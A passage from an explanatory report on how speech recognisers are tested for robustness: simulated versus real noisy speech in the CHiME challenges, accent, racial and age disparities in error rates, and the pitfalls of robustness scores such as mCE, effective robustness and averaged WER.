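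The formula was checked on 4,560 utterances spoken in real noisy places for CHiME-3. The speech level rose by 0.69 dB for each added decibel of noise, at the upper end of the published range. The speech level had to be estimated by separating the speech from the noise, and noise left in the estimate may have made the rise look steeper.

Next they remixed CHiME-2 with the same sentences, room and noise, but turned up each sentence by the amount the formula predicts. The table shows the share of letters and digits that the organisers' GMM-HMM recogniser got right at three of the test's six noise levels.

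| Noise level | SNR, fixed voice | Correct | SNR, raised voice | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 45.0 dB | 9.5 dB | 82.9% | 10.9 dB | 87.0% |
| 51.5 dB | 3.4 dB | 75.1% | 8.3 dB | 85.8% |
| 61.4 dB | −5.5 dB | 49.3% | 5.2 dB | 81.8% |

The original test greatly overstated how much the loudest noise would reduce accuracy for a person who speaks up. But the remix's 81.8% accuracy is probably too high for real talkers, because the remix changed only the volume. It left out the other Lombard changes, which lowered accuracy in Marxer and colleagues' experiment. Ribas and colleagues expect those changes to matter much less if the front end normalises its features well.

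### The same sentences, real and simulated

CHiME-3, in 2015, allowed a direct comparison of real and simulated noisy speech. Twelve Americans read *Wall Street Journal* sentences into a six-microphone tablet on buses, in cafés, in pedestrian areas, on busy streets and in a soundproof booth. For every real noisy utterance in the development and test sets, the organisers made a simulated version. They took the booth recording of the same sentence, delayed it to match the path from the mouth to each microphone, and added noise extracted from the real recording, at the same SNR.

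Vincent, Watanabe and colleagues (2017) compared results on real and simulated recordings in *An analysis of environment, microphone and data simulation mismatches*, using the challenge entries and new experiments. The organisers' neural-network recogniser, using one microphone, had a word error rate (WER) of 16.1% on real development speech and 14.3% on the simulated versions. On the test set the rates were 33.4% and 21.5%. The test talkers spoke less intelligibly in the noisy places than in the booth, while the development talkers were about equally clear in both. With so few talkers, a handful of people can produce such a gap, and no method of adding noise to booth speech would have revealed it.

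Vincent and colleagues consider it hard or even impossible to get the same error rate on simulated and real speech, because nobody says a sentence the same way twice. They ask instead whether a method that reduces errors on simulated speech also reduces them on real speech.

The clearest failure involved beamformers, which combine several microphones to favour sound from one direction. The simplest, delay-and-sum, shifts the signals so that the speech lines up and then averages them. Minimum variance distortionless response (MVDR) beamforming is more ambitious. At each frequency it gives microphone i a weight wᵢ, and chooses the weights that let through the least noise while leaving the speech unchanged:

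Σ wᵢdᵢ = 1

Here dᵢ describes how sound from the talker's direction is expected to reach microphone i. In the simulated recordings the speech arrives as dᵢ, because the organisers modelled only the direct path. On a real bus or street, nearby surfaces reflect some of the speech, so it arrives as dᵢ + eᵢ. The beamformer, with weights wᵢ, multiplies the speech by 1 + Σ wᵢeᵢ, which can be far from 1, and cancels part of the speech it is meant to preserve.

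The table gives WER on the development set from one team's comparison, in which the team retrained a GMM-HMM on each method's output. The Zelinski and Simmer filters remove noise left after delay-and-sum. Multichannel alignment measures how the speech differs between microphones and does not rely on the speaker's direction.

| Method | Real | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18.7% | 18.7% |
| Delay-and-sum | 12.4% | 14.5% |
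| Delay-and-sum, Zelinski filter | 14.3% | 15.3% |
| Delay-and-sum, Simmer filter | 12.8% | 14.1% |
| Multichannel alignment | 10.7% | 12.5% |
| MVDR | 18.2% | 10.8% |

MVDR was the best of the five methods on simulated speech and the worst on real speech. The other four ranked in the same order on both, except that two with close results swapped places. The problem was the assumed direction of the speech, not the MVDR principle. A version by the Japanese company NTT, which used the recording to estimate the path of the speech, worked about equally well on both and contributed to the winning entry.

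Tests on simulated recordings could also understate a method's benefit. Some teams processed the audio to remove reverberation, which reduced errors on the real recordings. Because the simulated recordings contained no reverberation, the same processing had little effect on them or increased errors.

### When the rankings agreed

Simulated scores were reliable for methods that relied on the properties of noise that mixing reproduced, mainly its spectrum and level. Five neural-network recognisers of different designs ranked in the same order on real and simulated speech. The best made 20% fewer errors than the worst on the real test set and 23% fewer on the simulated one. Different kinds of features also gave consistent results on real and simulated speech, provided that the audio had not first passed through the original MVDR beamformer. A beamformer controlled by a neural network trained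 only on simulated mixtures cut errors by 56% on real test speech and 55% on simulated speech.

Simulated data were also useful for training recognisers. One team found that a GMM-HMM trained only on simulated recordings made just 3 to 4% more errors on real speech than one trained on both real and simulated recordings.

Neural networks that clean the signal were less predictable. Vincent and colleagues trained one on either real recordings alone or real and simulated recordings together, and measured the word error rate in each case.

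| Training data | Real test | Simulated test |
|---|---|---|
| Real only | 22.2% | 16.2% |
| Real and simulated | 26.3% | 14.5% |

A developer who trusted the simulated test would have chosen the worse network for real use. The likely cause is the target that the network learns to produce, which is the clean booth recording for a simulated mixture but an estimate that still contains some noise for a real one. Learning from the noisier target may distort the speech less. When the researchers made the simulated targets imperfect in the same way, the error rate on real speech fell from 26.3% to 23.9%, so the targets explain part of the difference.

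### New places and new microphones

The other two mismatches mattered less than Vincent and colleagues had expected. They trained a recogniser on speech from three of the four places, tested it in the fourth, and compared it with one trained on the same amount of speech from all four.

| Test place (real speech) | Place missing from training | All four places in training |
|---|---|---|
| Bus | 35.5% | 32.8% |
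| Café | 20.9% | 19.4% |
| Pedestrian area | 15.7% | 13.5% |
| Street | 12.9% | 12.4% |

The amount of training data had a larger effect. Averaged over the four places, a recogniser trained on a quarter of the data had an error rate of 24.3%, against 19.5% with three quarters. Training on recordings from the same place as the test recordings didn't always help. On bus recordings, a recogniser trained only on street recordings had an error rate of 40.3%, against 45.6% for one trained only on bus recordings.

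The researchers also tried to predict these results without transcribing anything. They fitted a statistical model to the noise in each recording and measured how well it described noise from the other places. This similarity had no meaningful relationship to the error rates.

Training on one of the tablet's microphones and testing on another made little difference, but the number of microphones mattered much more. With delay-and-sum beamforming, the WER on real test speech was 11.3% with five microphones, 14.9% with three and 22.8% with one. All six of the tablet's microphones were of the same brand and type, so the experiment is weak evidence about unfamiliar equipment. On Aurora 4, which has 18 kinds of second microphone, changing the microphone reduced accuracy much more.

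CHiME-4 reused the previous round's recordings but ranked systems separately on six, two and one microphones. The organisers' new recogniser had error rates of 11.5%, 16.6% and 23.7% respectively on real test speech, and 10.9%, 15.3% and 20.8% on the simulated versions. The gaps were much smaller than in the previous round. For the two smaller sets, the organisers selected working microphones for each utterance, because some had failed during the real recordings. Their simulation had not included such failures.

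### From one reader to a room full of people

CHiME-4 still tested one person reading one sentence at a time. Beginning in 2018, CHiME-5 and CHiME-6 used recordings of real dinner parties, where four people chatted for more than two hours within range of six microphone arrays. Whisper large-v2 had a WER of more than 25% on these recordings. Most of the widely used test collections supply the start and end of each utterance. Cornell and colleagues argue that this makes results too optimistic, since a system in a real meeting has to find the speech and work out who is talking.

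CHiME-7 and CHiME-8 tested whether one system could handle different kinds of gatherings. The recordings ranged from two-person interviews to office meetings of up to eight people, and used 7 to 35 microphones. On the office meetings, called NOTSOFAR-1, the best systems had an error rate of about 11%, which also counts words assigned to the wrong speaker or the wrong time as errors.

Every team still relied on guided source separation, which uses estimates of who is talking when to separate the voices. Cornell and colleagues conclude that neural networks cannot yet separate voices reliably across complex scenes and different recording setups. One difficulty is that these networks usually need a clean copy of each voice to learn from, which recordings of overlapping speech in real rooms do not provide. Simulated speech was therefore still used for training after the tests had moved to real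 recordings. The organisers of NOTSOFAR-1, for example, supplied 1,000 hours of it for training and tested the systems on real meetings.

CHiME-9, whose results came out in 2026, went further. For one of its tasks, Nguyen, Zmolikova and colleagues (2025), in *A Cocktail-Party Benchmark*, recorded up to eight people holding up to four conversations at once around a table. A single 360-degree camera captured the video and audio. Audio-only recognisers had error rates above 100%. The best of the organisers' systems also used video of the speakers' faces and reached 49.9% on the development set, and most of its errors were words that the target speaker had not said. One entry later reduced the rate to 31.4% by combining the output of several systems.

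The other task fell between mixing and field recording, because the organisers controlled the noise but the talkers could hear and respond to it. Sutherland, Kuebert and colleagues (2026), in *CHiME-9 ECHI*, seated groups of four around a table to talk while 18 loudspeakers played cafeteria noise. The aim was to make the conversation clearer for wearers of smart glasses or hearing aids, so people judged the results.

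Real conversation has no clean original to compare a system's output with, so the organisers estimated one from microphones close to each speaker's mouth. Automatic scores based on these estimates often disagreed with listeners' ratings. Among systems for smart glasses, the winner scored 2.3 dB on a measure of SNR, below the organisers' baseline at 4.7 dB. Another team scored 5.5 dB, but listeners rated its output below the baseline. For hearing aids, the listeners' favourite also led the other entries on every automatic measure. Sutherland and colleagues suspect that the estimated originals and the measures, which may not suit conversation, both contributed to the disagreement.

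### Current recognisers on recordings from the wild

In *RW-Voice-EQ Bench*, Ayllon, Baird and colleagues (2026) at Hume AI, a company that develops voice AI, tested 40 recognisers on about 17 hours of English audio that they have not published. Most of the audio is conversation between two people, and the rest is short clips from online videos.

| Condition | WER, ten best systems | Median of all systems |
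|---|---|---|
| Background music | 2.6–4.0% | 4.8% |
| Background noise, such as crowds or traffic | 12.5–19.5% | 20.5% |
| Conversation | 6.5–8.8% | 9.6% |

The systems ranked differently on different types of recording. ElevenLabs Scribe made the fewest errors overall and on the clips with background sound, but Qwen3-ASR-1.7B and Google's Chirp 3 beat it on conversation. Scribe's error rate was higher on excited or amused speech (7.8%) than on angry or fearful speech (4.2%), and all ten leading systems showed the same pattern.

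Ayllon and colleagues attribute the gap between music and noise to the voices in crowd noise, which a recogniser can't easily distinguish from the speech it should transcribe. The recordings aren't enough to confirm this, because the 145 music clips and 315 noise clips come from different videos, with no measured SNR and no clean version of any clip. Video makers also often add music to a voice recorded close to a microphone, so some of the music clips may themselves be artificial mixtures.

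Real recordings also become less reliable as tests once they are public, because recognisers may have learned their transcripts. Ayllon and colleagues checked 11 recognisers on VoxPopuli, a widely used collection of parliamentary speeches with some mistakes in its official transcripts. Some recognisers reproduced the mistakes instead of the words in the audio, and some filled in names and numbers that the researchers had silenced. When a synthetic voice read the correct words, recognisers that had repeated a mistake largely stopped doing so, which suggests that they had learned to associate the original recording with its faulty transcript. Most of the 11 failed at least one such check, including several with the lowest published error rates.

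## How is robustness to different speakers tested?

Tests of robustness to speakers need recordings of many people, because no equation turns one person's speech into another's. Li and colleagues point out that methods that adjust for speakers also have no ideal voice to use as a target.

### Training without an ideal speaker

A speaker-independent recogniser learns from many people's speech and is then used to transcribe anyone. Li and colleagues warn that such a model may suit the average speaker without being the best model for any individual. Adaptation methods such as MLLR, which shifts the recogniser's Gaussians to fit a new voice, correct for this after training. Speaker adaptive training, introduced in 1996, also makes this kind of correction during training.

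Suppose that in one feature, talker A's values for two vowels are 10 and 12, and talker B's are 14 and 16. A pooled model has averages of 12 and 14, so A's second vowel looks exactly like the first. Speaker adaptive training instead gives each talker a shift, for example −2 for A and +2 for B, and keeps a shared model with the vowels at 12 and 14. Each vowel then has one sharp value. In general, training looks for the shared model Λ and the transforms W⁽¹⁾ to W⁽ᴿ⁾, one for each of R speakers, that make everyone's recordings Y⁽ʳ⁾ as probable as possible:

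maximise ∏ᵣ p(Y⁽ʳ⁾ | W⁽ʳ⁾(Λ))

The computer alternates between improving the transforms and improving Λ, as in joint training for noise. A shared model with the vowels at 0 and 2, and shifts of 10 and 14, would fit the example equally well, so the shared model doesn't need to resemble any real person.

The system needs some speech from each new speaker before it can estimate their transform. A single transform for many sounds also describes a deeper voice better than it describes a dialect, which may change the vowels in some words but not others. Removing accent information from a neural network is also hard. *ACES* (2026) reports that, in a wav2vec 2.0 recogniser tested on seven accents, weakening the internal features that revealed a speaker's accent could widen the performance gap between accents. Those features probably also help to identify the words.

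To test speaker independence, researchers keep everyone who speaks in the test out of the training data. Otherwise, a recogniser can score well by learning particular voices. Lippmann and colleagues did not separate training and test speakers in 1987, because each of their nine men had his own recogniser. The separation guarantees only that the test voices are new. If all the training and test speakers are adults with the same accent, the score doesn't show how the recogniser handles anyone else.

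### Five commercial recognisers in 2020

Koenecke, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition*, tested speech recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. They took 2,141 excerpts from each group, matched for the speaker's age and gender and the excerpt's length, and used only interviews with generally good sound quality.

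The average word error rate (WER) was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Microsoft's recogniser did best, with 27% and 15%, and Apple's did worst, with 45% and 23%. The rate was 41% for Black men and 30% for Black women, compared with 21% and 17% for white men and women. More than half the words were wrong in 23% of the excerpts from Black speakers and in 1.6% of those from white speakers.

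An average over all speakers can hide such a gap. If 90% of the speech in a test came from white speakers, these error rates would average 20.6%. If a new version lowered the rate for white speakers from 19% to 17% but raised it for Black speakers from 35% to 45%, the average would improve to 19.8%. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (2026), a survey, describes studies of multilingual recognisers in which gaps persisted or widened while the average improved.

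Error rates also varied among the Black speakers. A linguist went through 50 excerpts from each of the three places where they lived and counted features of African American Vernacular English, such as a dropped final consonant or the missing verb in "he a pastor".

| Place | Speakers | Median WER | Dialect features per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Princeville, North Carolina | 21 Black | 38% | 0.19 |
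| Washington, DC | 39 Black | 31% | 0.088 |
| Rochester, New York | 13 Black | 20% | 0.047 |
| Sacramento, California | 17 white | 18% | n/a |
| Humboldt County, California | 25 white | 15% | n/a |

All the white speakers lived in California and all the Black speakers in the East, so region could explain part of the gap. Old equipment could explain part of the Princeville result, because those interviews were recorded on cassette tape in 2004. But the Washington interviews were recorded digitally in 2016 and still had twice the error rate of the Humboldt County interviews.

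Koenecke and colleagues then looked for the cause. The recognisers' vocabularies included about 98 to 99% of the words that either group used. The Black speakers' word sequences were, on average, easier for three public language models to predict, partly because these speakers used fewer different words. The researchers also found 206 pairs of short phrases, such as "and then a lot of the", that a Black and a white speaker of the same gender and similar age had both said. On these phrases, the WER averaged over the five recognisers was 19% for Black speakers and 10% for white speakers. The gap was smaller in percentage points than on the full excerpts, but the ratio was still about two to one. They concluded that the cause was the recognisers' difficulty with pronunciation and rhythm, not with vocabulary or grammar.

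### Accent, age and illness since then

Newer recognisers have not reliably closed the gaps between accents. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Connecting the Dots*, ran 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of accented English that the systems' developers had not used for testing. In each set, they compared a standard American or southern British accent with the accent that had the highest average WER. The average gap ranged from 9 points, for Irish English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese speakers reading from *The Little Prince*. The gap shrank over time to a statistically significant degree in only two of the eight sets.

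New systems sometimes did much worse than old ones. Meta's MMS, built to cover more than a thousand languages, had a WER 65 points higher than an earlier version of Whisper on one set of sentences read by speakers of Nkore, a Ugandan language. Metzger and colleagues blame the choice of tests. Only 12 of the 61 evaluations in the developers' own reports took account of accent, so a loss on accented speech could easily go unnoticed.

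Picking the worst of up to 22 accents in each set makes the gaps look somewhat larger than a comparison with a typical accent would, because some accent has to be worst. All 16 systems also transcribed the same recordings, so a few unclear speakers in a small accent group would look like a lasting gap.

Ayllon and colleagues included accents in RW-Voice-EQ Bench, their test of 40 recognisers on unpublished recordings. They used 230 clips from online videos, ten for each of 23 accents, about an hour in total. Google's Gemini assigned the accents, and people checked the labels. Among selected systems, the word error rate was higher for non-native speakers than for native speakers, by 2.2 percentage points with ElevenLabs Scribe and 8.0 with AssemblyAI's Universal-3 Pro. The ten best systems had error rates of 4.4 to 7.0% on native English and 6.6 to 13.0% on English from places such as India,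 Nigeria and the Philippines, where it is widely used as a second language. Ten clips are too few to rank individual accents, but the broader groups are more informative. Comparing standard American with all other accents hid this gap, because the second group mixed native accents that were easy to transcribe with harder non-native ones.

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, tested nine recognisers on Fair-Speech, a dataset of about 26,500 recordings of Americans. They say everyone in the dataset reads the same sentences, which removes differences in vocabulary. All nine recognisers had their highest word error rate (WER) on Black speakers. The table shows results for four of them.

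| Recogniser | White | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | 10.5% | 18.6% | 4.6% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 9.4% | 10.2% | 3.3% |
| Granite Speech 8B | 7.6% | 12.1% | 6.1% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 2.8% | 8.5% | 2.8% |

Whisper large-v3 has the smallest gap in error rate between Black and white speakers, but Qwen3-ASR makes fewer errors for both groups, so a developer who looked only at the gap would choose the less accurate recogniser.

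Larger models weren't always more accurate. On Indian-accented speech from Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers, Whisper large-v3 had a WER of 19.0%, compared with 13.2% for the medium version. Half of large-v3's errors were inserted words, many of them in repeated phrases. A few such repetitions can account for most of the WER, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 9 to 44%.

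The age group with the highest error rate depended on the recogniser. On Fair-Speech, Whisper large-v3 had its highest error rate for people aged 46 to 65, at 11.4%, while Qwen3-ASR 1.7B had its lowest for the same group, at 2.8%. Children remain harder to transcribe for Whisper models of every size, according to work cited in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (2026).

Results for speech disorders are harder to compare. *Challenges in Automatic Speech Recognition for Adults with Cognitive Impairment* (2026) cites error rates of 15 to 34% for cognitively healthy older adults and 23 to 34% for people with memory complaints, mild impairment or dementia, across reading and spontaneous speech. The ranges overlap, so the task mattered as well as the diagnosis. The paper also lists worse results for people with Down syndrome, Parkinson's disease and dysarthria (poor control of the speech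 muscles).

Voice assistants that answer speech without a separate transcript show similar gaps. *When Entanglement Lower-Bounds Disparity* (2026) reports a test of two such models, including OpenAI's gpt-realtime-2, on spoken comprehension questions. They answered 94 to 95% correctly when the voice had a General American accent and 88 to 90% when it had a Mandarin accent. The voices were synthetic, which kept the wording identical, but a synthetic accent may differ from a real one.

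### Does noise widen the gaps?

In *PAREDA*, Jin, Srirag and Joshi (2026) tested accent together with speaking rate and noise. They recorded 3.9 hours of people summarising and discussing research papers on language processing, then sped up the recordings by half or added white noise. The paper gives the noise level as −10 dB but doesn't give a reference level, so the figure may not be a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR).

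| Condition | Recogniser | Australian | Indian | Northern Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Whisper | 18.2% | 9.6% | 15.0% |
| Normal | Phi-4 | 8.6% | 9.0% | 8.6% |
| Normal | CrisperWhisper | 5.1% | 4.1% | 4.4% |
| 1.5 times speed | Whisper | 26.0% | 14.8% | 20.8% |
| 1.5 times speed | Phi-4 | 20.8% | 16.2% | 23.0% |
| 1.5 times speed | CrisperWhisper | 25.6% | 17.1% | 22.2% |
| White noise | Whisper | 22.5% | 14.7% | 21.1% |
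| White noise | Phi-4 | 14.1% | 11.0% | 15.0% |
| White noise | CrisperWhisper | 10.9% | 9.5% | 27.7% |

Speed generally hurt recognition more than noise did. The gap between the best and worst columns grew from 1 point in normal conditions to 18 in noise with CrisperWhisper, and from less than half a point to 4 with Phi-4. With Whisper, it shrank slightly.

However, PAREDA has only one speaker for each accent, so the columns compare three people. Jin and colleagues also drafted the reference transcripts with CrisperWhisper before correcting them by hand, which may favour that system. CrisperWhisper writes out every "um", and fillers and single letters made up 16% of the errors in an analysis of a small Whisper model.

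Ginjala and colleagues tested far more speakers and measured each gap as the highest group's WER divided by the lowest. For most of the nine recognisers, noise as loud as the speech reduced the ratio between ethnic groups to between 59 and 97% of its value on the original recordings. But the ratio can shrink without recognition improving for any group. If two groups have error rates of 3% and 9%, and noise adds 6 points to both, the ratio drops from 3 to 1.7 while the gap stays at 6 points.

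Accent gaps widened for some recognisers. The table shows Qwen3-ASR 1.7B, which had the most even results across accents before the researchers added noise.

| Accent | Recordings | Original | 10 dB SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| African | 51 | 8.0% | 11.5% |
| Indian | 511 | 7.8% | 11.3% |
| English | 381 | 6.7% | 8.0% |
| US | 1,193 | 5.8% | 7.4% |
| Canadian | 99 | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Australian | 98 | 4.4% | 4.4% |

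The error rate for Canadian speakers probably fell by chance, since noise should not make recognition more accurate. The comparison of Indian and US speakers uses more recordings. Noise raised the error rate by 3.5 points for Indian speakers and 1.6 points for US speakers.

Evidence from speaker verification, which checks whether two recordings come from the same person, is also mixed. *InterBias-SV* (2026) reports that the average gap in error rate between women and men was 0.9 points in clean speech and between 1.2 and 4.9 points in nine noisy conditions. The gap didn't grow steadily as the noise got louder, and the noisy tests had about a ninth as many trials per group, which makes chance differences larger. Noise can therefore widen gaps, but the amount depends on the recogniser and can't be predicted from a test on one average speaker.

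### Competing explanations

Koenecke and colleagues think the likely cause is too little training audio from Black speakers, but they couldn't check because the companies had not published their training data. Adding speech from one group and measuring the change would be a more direct test. PAREDA comes close to this, since further training on its recordings cut the WER of a medium-sized Whisper model from 13.5% to 4.5%. But the same three people spoke in the training and test recordings, and the model could also have learned their technical vocabulary. Training on read speech in 164 accents had first raised the WER to 15.8%.

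Another possibility is that some groups' recordings are harder for any recogniser, because of poor microphones, background noise or less distinct speech. *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026) tests part of this by estimating the signal-to-noise ratio of each Fair-Speech recording and removing its effect on the error rate. The differences between ethnic groups remained in all 34 combinations of model and numerical precision, and the ratio between the worst and best groups grew by 15% on average. The estimate doesn't capture reverberation or distortion. The age results are stronger evidence against a purely acoustic cause, because the same age group had the worst results with Whisper and the best with Qwen3-ASR on the same recordings.

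Reference transcripts can also favour one dialect. If someone says "he a pastor" and the recogniser writes "he's a pastor", the score counts one error in three words. GPT-2, one of the language models that Koenecke and colleagues tested, gave the standard wording a much higher probability, so a recogniser with a similar language model would be more likely to make that mistake. The original transcripts also sometimes spelled "ask" as "aks" to match the speaker's pronunciation, and the researchers changed the spelling because no recogniser would produce it. But transcripts can't explain most of the gap they found, since the error rate was still about twice as high for Black speakers as for white speakers when both had said exactly the same words.

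## How should robustness be scored?

One recogniser can make fewer errors in noise than another and still look less robust if robustness is scored by the relative increase in errors from clean to noisy speech. In Seltzer, Yu and Wang's 2013 tests on Aurora 4, the GMM-HMM's word error rate rose from 12.5% on clean speech to 18.3% on noisy speech, a 46% increase. The error rate of their neural network, which took log-mel values as input, rose from 5.0% to 9.2%, an 84% increase.

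| Score | GMM-HMM | Neural network | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate in noise | 18.3% | 9.2% | Network |
| Rise from clean to noisy | 5.8 points | 4.2 points | Network |
| Noisy error divided by clean error | 1.46 | 1.84 | GMM-HMM |

The GMM-HMM scores better on the ratio because the network's advantage over it is smaller in noise. The network made 60% fewer errors than the GMM-HMM on clean speech and 50% fewer on noisy speech. Whenever a new system's percentage gain over an old one shrinks in noise, the new system has the higher, and therefore worse, ratio.

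Someone choosing a recogniser for a noisy place needs only the error rate in noise, here 92 wrong words per thousand against 183. The rise and the ratio can make bad recognisers look good. A program that never writes a word has a WER of 100% in every condition, so its rise is zero and its ratio is 1, both perfect scores. The rise and the ratio are more useful to developers. Noise accounts for about 46% of the network's errors on noisy speech but only 32% of the GMM-HMM's, so perfect noise compensation would help the network proportionally more.

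ETSI scored entries in its contests by their percentage improvement over a baseline. This measure depends on the baseline as well as the entry. A weak baseline, such as ETSI's old front end on unfamiliar microphones, makes every entry look good.

### Dividing by an older system's errors

The makers of ImageNet-C, the test of image classifiers on corrupted photographs, built a baseline into the score. The test has 15 types of corruption, each at five levels of severity. Let E(s,c) be a classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Hendrycks and Dietterich divide it by the error rate of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

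corruption error = Σₛ E(s,c) / Σₛ E_AlexNet(s,c)

The average over the 15 corruptions, as a percentage, is the mean corruption error (mCE). A second formula first subtracts each classifier's error rate on clean pictures:

relative corruption error = Σₛ [E(s,c) − E(clean)] / Σₛ [E_AlexNet(s,c) − E_AlexNet(clean)]

AlexNet scores 100 on both measures by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, a much more accurate network from 2015, scores 76.7 on the mCE and 105.0 on the relative version. It makes fewer errors than AlexNet on corrupted pictures but loses slightly more accuracy to the corruption. With JPEG compression, for example, AlexNet's average error rate is 60.7% and ResNet-50's is about 47%. Their error rates on clean pictures are 43.5% and 23.9%, so compression raises them by about 17 and 23 points.

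Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that robustness "in itself" had barely changed between AlexNet and ResNet-50. That conclusion depends on measuring lost accuracy in percentage points, which favours a classifier that was less accurate to begin with. Under Gaussian noise, AlexNet's accuracy falls from 56.5% to an average of 11.4%, a loss of 80% of its correct answers. ResNet-50's accuracy falls to an average of about 29%, so it loses about 62% of its correct answers. Yet the relative corruption error, which compares the losses in points, is 104 for the same noise, which ranks ResNet-50 behind AlexNet.

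### Better than its accuracy predicts

More accurate systems usually do better on difficult inputs too, so a recogniser may score well in noise only because it is more accurate overall. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tried to separate robustness from overall accuracy. In their example, classifier A gets 80% of ordinary test pictures right and 75% of pictures from a shifted test. Classifier B gets 90% and 76%. B is more accurate on both tests, but its accuracy falls by 14 points on the shifted one, compared with 5 for A.

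Their answer, effective robustness, compares each classifier with what its ordinary accuracy would lead one to expect:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

Here acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β is the shifted accuracy typical of classifiers with that ordinary accuracy. β comes from a line fitted through 78 classifiers trained without any special method for robustness. If such classifiers usually fell from 80% on the ordinary test to 70% on the shifted one, and from 90% to 80%, A would be 5 points above β and B 4 points below it.

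A method can also raise effective robustness, ρ, by making a classifier worse on ordinary pictures. Taori and colleagues therefore add relative robustness, the gain in accuracy on the shifted test over the same classifier without the method. The two measures can have opposite signs. On a test of neighbouring video frames, classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs averaged 6.7 points of effective robustness, but among ResNet-50 networks this training lowered accuracy on the shifted test by 8.5 points on average.

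Effective robustness on one test may be a poor guide to effective robustness on another. Across the classifiers with special training or extra data, effective robustness averaged over many artificial image corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, a newly collected set of photographs.

Radford and colleagues controlled for accuracy on ordinary data by comparing Whisper with a recogniser that did equally well on LibriSpeech. This is simpler than fitting a line between accuracy on ordinary data and accuracy on shifted data, which requires many systems and a consistent relationship between the two. Earlier work on images suggested that noise can break that relationship.

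In *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Speech Command Recognition Models*, Baranger and Maison (2025) tested whether networks that are more accurate on clean speech are also more accurate in noise. They trained 40 neural networks of different designs and sizes to recognise 35 one-word commands, then tested them on clean recordings and on the same recordings with noise at an SNR of 5 dB. Accuracy on clean speech accounted for 71% of the variation in noisy accuracy among networks trained on clean speech, and for more than 87% among those trained on noisy speech. The relationship was weaker for commands from other collections, with new speakers, and it began to break down among the least accurate networks. Because the study covers only single words at one noise level, it is weak evidence about dictation.

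They also proposed two scores for evaluating a change in training. Let x and y be a network's accuracies on the clean and shifted tests before the change, and x′ and y′ the same accuracies after it.

F = average of (x′ − x) + (y′ − y)

R = average of |x − y| / |x′ − y′|, minus 1

F, called fairness, measures the total gain in accuracy. R, called robustness, measures how far the gap between the two tests has closed. Adding vehicle and motor noise to the training data gave an F of −0.06 and an R of 30.41 on new speakers from Common Voice. Accuracy fell, but the gap apparently became 31 times smaller.

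That huge R probably comes from a handful of networks. If one network's gap shrinks from 6 points to 0.005, its ratio is 1,200, which adds 30 to an average over 40 networks. Baranger and Maison take the positive values of R to mean that the noise-trained networks were more robust to new speakers. But the best network trained on noise got almost twice as many of the Common Voice commands wrong as the best one trained on clean speech (5.4% against 2.8%).

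### Averages and weights

The choice of how to average over noises and noise levels can reverse a ranking. Suppose recogniser A gets 1% of words wrong at 20 dB and 40% at 0 dB, while B gets 2% and 36% wrong. B has the lower average error rate, 19% against 20.5%. But B makes twice as many errors as A at 20 dB and 10% fewer at 0 dB, so B looks 45% worse when these percentage changes are averaged. The ranking reverses because the hardest condition has the most influence on the average error rate, while the easiest has the most influence on the average percentage change.

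The best choice depends on how the system will be used. B makes fewer errors for anyone who does more than a fifth of their talking at 0 dB. Typical noise levels differ between devices, as Ribas and colleagues' calculations for an office and a kitchen showed. Reporting error rates for each noise level, as in Aurora 2, lets readers weight them to suit their own use.

ImageNet-C divides a classifier's error rate on each corruption by AlexNet's, which also gives the corruptions different weights. AlexNet's average error rate is 56.5% on changes in brightness and 92.3% on impulse noise (randomly coloured pixels), so one point of error on brightness counts 1.6 times as much as one on impulse noise. The choice of baseline can therefore change the ranking, although Hendrycks and Dietterich wrote that "any baseline will do". If one classifier has error rates of 30% on brightness and 80% on impulse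 noise, and another has 36% and 73%, the second has the lower plain average. After division by AlexNet's errors, the first has the lower average, 69.9 against 71.4.

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans Noguero and colleagues, 2024) adapts this idea to speech recognition. It divides the rise in WER relative to clean speech by the loss of sound quality, estimated using two programs that predict how people would rate a recording. Errors on mildly degraded speech therefore count for more. This score doesn't depend on an old recogniser, but the tests of speech enhancement showed that sound quality is an unreliable guide to recognition errors.

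A single extreme failure can also distort the average WER. When Whisper gets stuck repeating a phrase, one transcript can have a WER far above 100%. *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026) reports a word accuracy (100% minus WER) as low as −2061%, which is a WER of 2161%. One such transcript among 100 would raise the average WER to almost 22% even if the other 99 were perfect.

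They dealt with this by counting every negative accuracy as zero. Without that step, the correlation between the accuracy of a small English-only Whisper model and that of human listeners across clean, noisy and enhanced speech fell from 0.99 to 0.50. An alternative is the match error rate, which divides the errors by the errors plus the correct words and so never exceeds 100%. When a system transcribes a spoken "yes" as "yes it is", its match error rate is 67% and its WER is 200%. Both methods make the average more stable, but they score a long transcript of repeated nonsense about the same as a blank one.

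Scoring also needs a rule for when a system returns no transcript. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven current systems on sentences with several people talking in the background, and WERs ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%. Google's Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds on 67 of the 100 recordings, and these were counted as empty transcripts. On the other 33, its WER was 40.3%, near the best in the test, so its overall score mostly measured failures to answer.

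### Comparison with human listeners

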